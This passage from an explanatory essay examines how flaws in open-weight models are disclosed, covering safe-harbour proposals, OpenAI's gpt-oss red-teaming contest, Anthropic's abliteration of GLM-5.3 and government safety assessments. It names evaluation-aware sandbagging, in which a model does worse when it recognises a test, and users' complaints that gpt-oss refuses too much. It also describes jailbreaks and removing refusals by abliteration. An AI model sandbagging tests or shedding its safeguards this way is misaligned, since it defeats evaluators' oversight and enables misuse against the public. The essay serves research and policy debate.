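Companies also began to pay for reports, as Google and Mozilla did for their browsers. Legal protection took longer. According to Schneier, the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's video encryption but withheld it because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced only in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the main anti-hacking law.

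### Why open weights are different

Schneier plotted the danger from a flaw as a curve over time and called the area under it the window of exposure. Suppose a flaw does harm at a daily rate *a* while few people know about it and at a higher rate *b* once it is public. A fix ends the harm. If the finder stays silent until the vendor produces a fix on day *T*, the total harm is *aT*. If publishing immediately gets the vendor to produce the fix by an earlier day *t*, the total is *bt*. If *b* is three times *a*, publishing does less harm when the fix arrives in less than a third of the time.

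A browser flaw is eventually fixed whether or not it is published, but a weakness in a downloaded model is never fixed in the copies people already have, so it causes harm for as long as they use them. By this reasoning, publishing the weakness can only make matters worse, because it can increase the rate of harm but can't bring a fix sooner.

Publishing a weakness in an open model does not always greatly increase the harm, and a fix is not always the only way to reduce it. By 2024 it was widely known that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals, so another account of how to do it gave attackers little help. People who learn about a weakness can also protect themselves by switching to another model or putting a filter in front of the one they have.

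Ordinary software can also remain vulnerable after a fix is released. Vendors had released patches for the flaws behind the 2001 worms up to a year in advance, as Culp pointed out, but few people had installed them. An old copy of a model remains vulnerable in a similar way, except that its owner has no patch to install.

It is also hard to decide who should receive the report. A browser has one maker, but several people may have modified a model before a company put it into an app. For example, one person may have fine-tuned a Llama model, another merged it with a second model, and a third quantized the result. Any of them could have introduced the weakness. If the fault is in the program that runs the model, such as llama.cpp, its maintainers can fix it like any other software bug. If it is in the weights, the person who published them can upload a better version but can't make anyone download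 it.

### What a private report can still do

Privately reporting a weakness to a developer can improve its next model if the developer is still training it. The developer could, for example, teach the model to explain its refusals, which made abliteration less effective in three small models. Publication gives the developer the same information, so a private report is more helpful only if attackers would otherwise use the weakness in the meantime, or if the developer would release the new model before it could respond to a public report.

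Disclosure can also protect people who use an open model through a company's service. The company can replace a faulty copy on its servers, as Perplexity did when its 8-bit model refused political questions. It can also screen requests before they reach the model. These measures don't help people who run the model themselves, but they may protect a large share of users.

Evaluators could use early notice to repeat a test before the claim spreads and to check other models for the same weakness. This would be particularly useful for hobbyists' findings, which often rest on a few examples. Defenders may also need time. If a modified model becomes good at attacking a certain kind of software, its maintainers can repair the software even though nobody can repair the model.

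*Evaluation without Generation* (2026) contains a rare example of coordinated disclosure that suits open models. It presents a way to detect whether someone has specialised a model for harmful uses, such as making child sexual abuse material, without having the model produce any. The researchers ask anyone who finds a way to fool the detector to write to them privately with a demonstration and any plans for publication. They promise to help repair it and encourage publication once every current user has the repaired version. This can work because a small number of known organisations would run the detector, so its makers can still update it however many modified models people trying to evade it may have.

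Private disclosure is difficult for a popular open model because the report may have to reach many people. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with anyone except the maker, because wider sharing has led to leaks and slower repairs. A hobbyist who tells only the original developer leaves out the people who repackage the model and the companies that have built products on it, but telling all of them is close to publishing the report.

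### What people do now

People who modify models mostly post a result as soon as it works, as Bloc97 did with a formula for longer context windows and FailSpy did with abliterated Llama models. Nobody regards these results as flaws to report, because they are what their makers wanted. Uploading an uncensored model discloses the method, proves that it works and supplies a tool for using it. Schneier's distinction between a demonstration and an attack tool that anyone can use is hard to apply when the demonstration is a model that runs with one command.

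EleutherAI released models openly but kept some discoveries to itself because it considered them hazardous to spread. In February 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, then the largest openly available language model of its kind. Its co-founder Connor Leahy had argued that safety researchers needed access to the weights of such models, and that well-funded groups could build their own anyway. EleutherAI still avoided releasing models that would advance the state of the art. Conjecture, an AI safety company that Leahy helped to found, went further and adopted a formal policy against leaking anything that might speed up the development of very powerful AI.

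Unlike coordinated disclosure, this kind of secrecy has no recipient and no end date, because a technique that makes models more capable is not a flaw that someone can fix. Without a record of what was withheld, outsiders cannot judge whether EleutherAI withheld the right things, and it is hard to assess the alleged silence over step-by-step prompting. A volunteer group that works on Discord would also find it hard to keep secrets, since people can join and leave freely and nobody has signed a contract.

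Academic papers often include an ethics statement that explains what the researchers disclosed and to whom. In November 2026, *Look Here, Then Decide* described a system in which small models on ordinary graphics cards find security flaws in software. The researchers are reporting each flaw to the software's maintainers, and the paper names no affected project. They published the system's design so that defenders would know how cheap such searches have become, but withheld the data, the lists of suspected flaws and the working attacks. A hobbyist could likewise publish an idea and withhold the working material. This is less useful for abliteration, because a competent programmer who knows the idea can soon write the code.

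The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. On one test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4, up from 24.4 for the previous version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the two-week delay to evaluate the model's safety with selected security partners.

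*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. It also reports that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work on a company's own service, but someone who runs the downloaded weights can leave them out. Only the training comes with the weights, and by October abliterated versions were on Hugging Face.

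The timing was sensible because a developer can't take back an open model once it is released. Defenders could also use the hosted version to look for flaws in their own software while Z.ai could still monitor it for abuse. But two weeks is short, given that Project Zero allows 90 days to fix a single flaw and a model like GLM-5.3 might find many.

It is harder to say how much danger the delay was meant to prevent. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, warned after the launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". In July the US and British AI safety institutes had found that Kimi K3, another leading open model, failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. That result is only partly reassuring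 about GLM-5.3, because GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on the same set of tests in Z.ai's own trials.

### Proposals for reform

Most proposals for protecting outside testers are based on the problems of people who test models through a company's service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues examined the policies of seven AI companies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024). They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They also found that existing legal protections mostly covered traditional security research, such as testing for unauthorised account access, and left out most research on how models behave.

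"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules, treats their work as authorised under US anti-hacking law, and waives any terms of use that would forbid it. Under the technical one, the company makes reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts, offers an appeal if it does, and restores accounts it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company does not have the final say on whether a researcher acted in good faith. Neither safe harbour protects researchers from criminal charges.

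Longpre and colleagues wrote with hosted, proprietary systems in mind. They note that researchers liked Llama because it could be tested on their own machines without the risk of losing an account. Someone with downloaded weights therefore already has most of the protection that the technical safe harbour offers. The legal safe harbour would still help somewhat, because a model's licence can impose conditions. Meta, for example, reserved the right to judge whether researchers had acted in good faith, and could revoke their permission to use even Llama 2.

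OpenAI widened its own safe harbour to include some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bounty programmes for others, published a standard safe harbour that organisations can adopt for tests of their AI systems. It covers unintended behaviour as well as conventional security flaws. Under HackerOne's general terms, research done to extort does not count as good faith. An organisation that adopts such terms can permit tests of what it controls, but it cannot give permission on behalf of strangers who have modified its models. A hobbyist testing a copy at home has little need for permission.

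A hobbyist is more likely to need somewhere to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting flaws in AI. The four run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept reports only about those companies' own systems. The other eight, which include CERT and several public databases of AI incidents, accept reports about any system, so hobbyists can use them to report flaws in modified open models. But many AI researchers had never heard of these channels. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, which could deter hobbyists, many of whom use pseudonyms.

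FLARE-AI is the researchers' attempt to create a single form for all of this. It has six required fields, and the reporter can download the finished report or send it to a choice of developers, security agencies and databases. The form stores nothing by default. It builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others on reporting flaws from outside AI companies, and keeps that paper's broad definition of a flaw, which includes any behaviour that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This definition works for an open model whose developer has published such a policy. It is less helpful for an uncensored merge, because the only person with a policy may be the merge's maker, who wanted the behaviour.

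Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread from one model to another through fine-tuning. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Hugging Face and the main AI companies, but no community of people who modify models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that a coordinating centre label each report and that organisations subscribe to the labels they care about, so that Meta might receive everything marked "Llama 3.3". Repackagers and companies that use Llama could subscribe too, so warnings would reach people the finder could not have identified.

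Bounties have a narrower scope. OpenAI invites reports of security flaws "in our systems". In 2026 Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne for reporting ways to make its hosted model Claude Fable 5 help with cyberattacks despite its safeguards. It also published a draft scale that rates the severity of such jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Reviewers score how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other criteria.

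The programme covers only the hosted model, but the scale could be applied to open ones. Abliteration would score high for breadth, ease and availability, since Heretic is free and suppresses most safety refusals. The level would then depend on the model, so removing refusals from a small model with little knowledge of hacking might rate CJS-0, while doing the same to GLM-5.3 could rate much higher. Anthropic also lists the lack of a quick remedy as a reason to raise the level, and downloaded weights normally have none. Strong uncensored models could lower the ratings of jailbreaks in hosted models, because the scale compares each jailbreak with the tools attackers already have.

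### Publish now or wait

The best argument for publishing a weakness in an open model immediately is that the finder doesn't know most of the people who can act on it. Someone who notices that a popular 4-bit copy no longer refuses most of the requests the original refused cannot write to everyone who has downloaded it. A public post may reach them, and they can switch to a better copy the same day. Attackers learn little from the post, since they could already have downloaded an uncensored model, so delaying a finding like this has almost no benefit.

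The argument for publishing full details is weaker when the finding is a new way to remove safeguards, because users may need the warning but do not need the code. Schneier argued that people ignore warnings without proof. Hobbyists have more reason than most to fear being ignored, because they have no institution behind them. They could instead give the proof to an independent evaluator, if one is willing to respond to someone using a pseudonym, and publish the evaluator's result.

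Supporters of immediate publication can also point out that Project Zero publishes the details when a vendor says it won't fix a flaw. If no fix is coming, there is nothing to wait for. But Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that there are few of them, that fixes usually follow soon, and that attackers must do much more work to turn a report into an attack. A program that automatically removes a model's refusals meets none of these conditions. It is closer to the easy-to-use attack tools that Schneier thought nobody should distribute, even though he supported full disclosure.

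The best argument for delay is that publication cannot be undone, while a finder who waits can still publish later. Waiting is most valuable when someone can use the time, for example when a developer is about to release a new model with the same weakness. Z.ai's two weeks were useful for this reason, even if they were too few.

One objection to delaying disclosure is that other people may find the same weakness in the meantime. Project Zero sets deadlines partly because attackers often discover the same flaws as researchers, and thousands of hobbyists are experimenting with the same few models. Delay also favours people with connections. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who shared sensitive results only with close contacts, which kept the findings from the public and made them harder to reproduce. And if no date is set, the details can stay secret and the developer can have no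 reason to act, as happened with vendors in the early CERT years. A hobbyist who decides to wait should tell the developer at the start when the details will come out, perhaps after 90 days or just before the next release, whichever is sooner.

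## Credit and working relations with AI companies

People who find a weakness in an open model can seldom get it fixed, and most are unpaid, so recognition may be their main reward. Companies and academics have credited them unevenly. The table compares the earliest dated public record of each of six findings with an early formal paper on the same subject. The paper for the idea that models play characters, *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023), cites janus's "Simulators".

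| Finding | First public trace | Early formal paper | Does the paper cite the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out steps helps a model reason | Posts by kleptid and Robertson, 2020 | Nye and colleagues, December 2021 | No |
| Models play characters | janus, September 2022 | Shanahan and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, though Wang and colleagues (2025) do not |
| Squeezing positions lengthens the context window | kaiokendev, June 2023 | Chen and colleagues, June 2023 | Yes, as concurrent work |
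| One direction controls refusal | Arditi, Obeso and colleagues' forum post, April 2024 | The same group's paper, June 2024 | Same authors |
| A program can automate abliteration | Weidmann's Heretic, November 2025 | 10a Labs' census, September 2026 | Yes, it names the tool |
| Small open models can detect an injected concept | Vogel's post, 2025 | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026 | Vogel is the first author |

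Eric Hartford's uncensored model of May 2023 has no row because the paper by Qi and colleagues, five months later, tested a different claim.

### Why some people got credit

The clearest omission is in the first row, and pseudonyms don't explain it. Google gave no credit to Zach Robertson, who signed a real name, while janus and kaiokendev were cited under pseudonyms. Pseudonyms have more effect on how precise and useful the credit is. An and colleagues credited two Reddit posts to "LocalLLaMA", so anyone searching for papers that cite bloc97 by name would miss theirs. A citation of kaiokendev can't support a job application unless kaiokendev reveals who they are.

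Lost posts also explain little about why Google's researchers didn't cite the hobbyists. 4chan deletes old threads, so part of the AI Dungeon players' evidence survives only because somebody saved it. But Kleptid's and Robertson's posts stayed online, and the researchers could have cited either one if they had known about it.

The lack of a controlled test probably mattered more. Robertson described a session that worked after a lot of coaching, whereas bloc97 posted something an engineer can use immediately: a formula, a comparison of perplexity scores and a notebook that anyone could run. But a test isn't always necessary. Shanahan and colleagues cited "Simulators" for its way of thinking about models, although it contained no measurements.

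Companies may also avoid citing sources that could embarrass them. 4chan is notorious for abuse, and much of the demand for uncensored models comes from people who write erotica, so a corporate author might leave such sources out, though no document shows that anyone did. Citing Robertson's post would not have been embarrassing, since it was on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read. OpenAI's researchers were also willing to discuss DAN, a character that ChatGPT users invented.

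The record best fits the explanation that people cite work someone has shown them. Somebody told Meta's team about kaiokendev's post just before the team released its paper. McDonell and Reynolds had spent time among GPT-3 enthusiasts before they wrote with Shanahan. There is no sign that anyone pointed Google's researchers to the AI Dungeon posts. Six findings are too few to be sure of this explanation. Missing credit is easy to add later. Meta credited bloc97 in a revised version of the Code Llama paper, and Google's researchers could still add a similar footnote.

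### From tinkering to a research job

Theia Vogel, who released the repeng library in January 2024, is the best-documented example of a hobbyist who became a recognised researcher. Vogel studied computational linguistics and worked full-time at SecureDNA, which builds a system that screens synthetic DNA orders for hazardous material. Vogel then did independent AI research with computing time granted by the company Prime Intellect, held a 2024 fellowship from New Science, and worked at Nous Research, the group behind the YaRN paper on longer context windows. Vogel now studies the personas of language models in the Alignment of Complex Systems group. Only the fellowship is dated in Vogel's own account, so the exact order of the other steps is unclear.

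Each step provided something that a person working alone usually lacks. Strangers could run the library themselves, which gave them a reason to trust Vogel's technical ability. The grant covered computing costs, which often limit a hobbyist's experiments. The research group provided colleagues and, with them, a much larger version of the first introspection test.

Vogel was less of an amateur than the word "hobbyist" suggests, because screening DNA orders is professional safety work, though in biology. Someone with that background already knows how to build a careful test. A teenager with the same graphics card and curiosity would probably have had a harder time.

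Bloc97 and emozilla gained recognition by writing the YaRN paper, so two of the clearest cases involve Nous Research. Arditi joined a research training programme. Hartford stayed outside research institutions and accepted a commission from Venice.ai, which paid for a product rather than a research finding. Hobbyists can also enter contests. In one run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, entrants competed for $171,800 and could be credited and paid under their online handles. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped fund it.

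This movement makes it hard to count hobbyists' discoveries. A count of formal papers signed by people without an institution would include the refusal direction paper, because Arditi signed as "Independent" despite having funding and a supervisor. It would leave out the introspection paper, which grew from an experiment that Vogel ran between jobs. Counting the work of everyone who had ever been a hobbyist would credit hobbyists with much of what professional researchers do.

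Classifying people by the position they held when they did the work gives better answers, but it requires dates, which people's own accounts often lack. It also splits a single line of research, separating the first experiment from the proper test. Because groups such as Nous Research hire people who have found something, those still working outside will always look less productive than the community that trained them.

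### OpenAI's contest

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight gpt-oss models and invited the public to compete to find flaws in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, which could run on most computers with 16 gigabytes of memory. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the contest was meant for researchers, developers and "AI hobbyists", which makes this one of the few times a leading company has addressed hobbyists by name.

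OpenAI ran the contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025) lists ten prizes of $50,000 each and seven judges. Three judges worked at OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. According to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 5,900 people took part and submitted more than 600 entries. Fewer than 2 per cent of entries could win a prize, and the prize money came to roughly $800 per entry, too little for most people to justify the work financially.

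In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, the participant ndurner describes a closing workshop where 15 teams presented their results. Ndurner's favourite was by Charles Ye and Jasmine C., who found that gpt-oss-20b could mistake text from the user for its own reasoning about policy. A chat model should distinguish the two, and it should give a developer's rules more weight than a user's message. Ye and Jasmine C. then trained a classifier on the model's internal activity to identify which role a passage belonged to, and it grouped the user-written reasoning with the model's real reasoning.

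That second step required access to the weights, and it explained why the method of fooling the model worked. The same weakness appeared in o4-mini, which OpenAI had not released for download. Because OpenAI could change o4-mini on its own servers, paying people to study the open model also helped protect a closed one.

Ndurner's entry received an honourable mention. In *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, ndurner reports that the jury singled out the work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently or does worse when it appears to recognise a test. This matters to evaluators because their tests would not measure the model's ordinary behaviour. A team led by Shuo Chen, in an academic group in Munich, finished in the top 20 with an entry on weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about whether to comply.

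It is less clear how many of the successful entrants were hobbyists. Holistic AI, which sells large companies software for managing AI systems, was among the ten winners, and Chen's team was academic. The contest shows that outsiders can find flaws that a leading company missed, but some of those outsiders were professionals.

The rules of OpenAI's red-teaming challenge also suited people who prompt models better than people who modify them. Weedon (2025) notes in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* that OpenAI wanted "novel" vulnerabilities that nobody had identified. By 2025 it was widely known that editing a model's weights could remove its refusals, a method called abliteration, so a gpt-oss-20b modified this way probably would not have qualified. The contest also opened on the day OpenAI published the weights, which was too late to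 improve gpt-oss itself. The entrants' findings could help only with later models and with those on OpenAI's servers.

### The document recovered from Claude

The other well-known case of an outsider dealing with a company involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In late November 2025, Richard Weiss published on LessWrong a long document recovered from the model. It described the character and values Anthropic wanted Claude to have. Anthropic had not published the document, and readers could not tell at first whether it was real, because language models can invent convincing text about themselves.

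Within days Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that the company had trained Claude on it. She said that recovered versions were mostly faithful but not always accurate, and that Anthropic intended to publish the full document. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, a long statement of how the model should act and why.

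Weiss had not modified a model, as Claude's weights are not public, so his case is closer to that of the AI Dungeon players than to FailSpy's or Vogel's. Anthropic already knew about the document, but it was a safety-relevant finding for outsiders, who had been debating how a model acquires its default persona. It was evidence that Anthropic had trained a model on a detailed description of the character it was supposed to play.

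The episode went well because Anthropic replied. The model was closed, so only the company could say whether Weiss had found a real document or an elaborate invention, and it had no obligation to do so. Had the model been open, sceptics could have downloaded the weights and repeated the experiment, as Godet and others did after Vogel's introspection post. Askell's reply gave Weiss's work a credibility that other users' checks could not have. Whether Weiss made Anthropic publish sooner is less clear. The company says it was already planning to publish, and nothing public contradicts that.

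### Companies weaken the safeguards themselves

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the models could become if people misused them. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accompanied a longer study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could do great harm. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser, and on hacking puzzles in a programming environment. OpenAI calls this malicious fine-tuning.

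The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both areas. OpenAI also compared the result with other open models and found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one of them came close without special training. The company concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

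This was a much harder test than asking the published model harmful questions, and OpenAI sensibly ran it while it could still decide not to release the weights. But the second comparison depends on what competitors have already published. If each developer reasons that its model adds little to those already available, a long series of small steps can lead to a dangerous model even though no single step looked dangerous. The estimate also becomes outdated, because it describes what OpenAI's own team managed in 2025, and people can keep improving their fine-tuning methods for years after a release.

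The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also tested open models, with less drastic methods. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI gave the model 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, both unaltered and combined with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

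CAISI got different results when it asked GLM-5.2 to carry out tasks instead of answering questions. The model never refused on ten tasks that involved building an exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison.

CAISI warns that its results are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because people can remove an open model's refusals by abliteration or other methods. It did not test an abliterated version. This made little difference for exploit building, where there were no refusals to remove. It matters more for biology, where GLM-5.2 refused some requests and the assessment does not show how an altered copy would have answered them.

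CAISI also used an 8-bit quantized copy, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. To check that quantization had not damaged the model, CAISI repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one on science and one on mathematics. Both measure capability, and Kadadekar's experiments showed that a copy can keep its capability and still lose refusals. The safeguard results hold for the 8-bit version but may not hold for the smaller copies that people run at home.

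Anthropic went further and abliterated a competitor's model, GLM-5.3, as hobbyists do. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the experiment, which Fasano and colleagues published on 29 September. The abliteration took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400. The altered copy refused between 2 and 12 per cent of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90 per cent for the original, and its score on science questions did not fall. In simulated attacks, it complied in all 50 trials, while the original complied in 64 per cent when given a simple cover story.

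Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could remove the safeguards of one of the strongest open models for about $1,200. That is far more than the 20 cents Qi and colleagues spent to do the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the model needs data-centre hardware, but a determined individual could still do it by renting the machines.

### Did they learn this from hobbyists?

Such tests might seem to make hobbyists' work redundant, because a company can remove refusals more carefully than most hobbyists, measure the result and compare it with models that outsiders can't examine. Anthropic's experiment already showed that GLM-5.3's refusals can be removed, so nobody needs to upload another modified version to prove it.

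Hobbyists, though, had released modified versions about a month before Anthropic published. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, according to *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*, and Vonk notes that modified versions were online within days. Anthropic added the cost, the refusal rates before and after modification, and a check that the model had kept its abilities.

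Official tests also cover few altered models. Anthropic and OpenAI each altered models in their own way and tested how much harm they could do. Many different people made the altered models on Hugging Face, and some of these models behave in ways that a carefully made one would not. A company that tests its own altered copy is unlikely to find refusals that return after quantization, as in Perplexity's model, or a model like DarkIdol that a scanner misses.

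There is some evidence that hobbyists have influenced these tests. The clearest is that CAISI used "abliteration" as an ordinary technical term in a government assessment two years after FailSpy coined "abliterated". CAISI also used attacks that outsiders had published. Besides the 30 jailbreaks, it took the texts of 31 public attacks from online sources to test whether a model could be hijacked while working through somebody's email or documents. People who write jailbreaks don't always modify models, but government evaluators now reuse the work of both groups.

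Abliteration came from Arditi and colleagues, and malicious fine-tuning resembles the academic experiments of 2023. OpenAI was already making helpful-only models for its internal tests, so it did not need a hobbyist to show it how. None of these developers has said that a hobbyist's uncensored model led it to test for the worst case.

Hobbyists more plausibly influenced what companies and governments expected to happen after a model's release. Thousands of uncensored models are in circulation, so an altered copy is the realistic case to test. CAISI's warning about abliteration and Anthropic's decision to perform the technique are consistent with this influence, though a careful evaluator might have reached the same view from the academic papers alone.

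Evaluators may have less time than before to run such tests and act on the results. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. What a closed model can do with its safeguards off is a fair indication of what people will later be able to do at home with an open one.

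### Licences and suspicion

Some developers forbid what hobbyists do. Meta's acceptable-use policy for Llama 3.2 prohibits intentionally removing or getting around safety measures, and Google's terms for its early Gemma models prohibit attempts to circumvent safety filters. Others use far more permissive licences. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and share a work for almost any purpose, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under the similarly permissive Apache licence. GLM-5.3's terms are close to the MIT licence, except for one clause that applies above $10 billion, which affects very large businesses but not hobbyists.

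The restrictive terms have not prevented much modification. Abliterated versions of Llama and Gemma are easy to find, and researchers such as Messenger use them. A ban on removing safeguards gives criminals no reason to comply, but it can deter university researchers from studying the effects, since their lawyers may take the licence seriously. A developer could avoid this by allowing modification for research and requiring anyone who shares an altered model to label it. That would not stop misuse either, but it would leave better records of altered models.

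Many hobbyists also think that safeguards make models worse. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, a university AI security team, describe hostility to gpt-oss among users of open models, who thought it too cautious to be useful or blamed its safety training for poor performance. OpenAI was inviting hobbyists to look for ways past the safeguards while some of them complained that there were too many. Both the search and the complaints may have been justified, since a model can refuse harmless requests and still let harmful ones through.

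A deeper suspicion is that safety rules protect established companies from cheap competition. Baptista and Chen reported that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that such technology should not be controlled by a few companies with closed models. Vonk, who favours running models at home, makes a milder version of the point. Anthropic does not release its own weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap rival, and Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test the models that follow GLM-5.3. Vonk thinks this request can be both sincere and convenient for Anthropic.

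Because Anthropic has an interest in the matter, a second measurement is useful. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for cyberattacks so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. CAISI has interests too, as an American agency judging a Chinese product. However, only its first conclusion supports Anthropic's warning, since the second makes the model look less exceptional.

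According to Blog Donweb, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. Six weeks is a short time, however, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, if any. The observation counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence of what people will do with the model in a year.

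Hobbyists have some grounds for seeing a double standard in who may use a model without safeguards. OpenAI kept helpful-only models for its own tests, and CAISI measured the hacking skills of American models with some of their safeguards switched off. The companies can answer that they know who has access to those versions and can withdraw that access, which is impossible once a model has been downloaded. That is a good argument for restricting the most dangerous models but a poor one for treating someone who edits a small Llama model at home as a threat. A licence that treats them as one gives them a reason to use a pseudonym and keep no records of how they changed the model.
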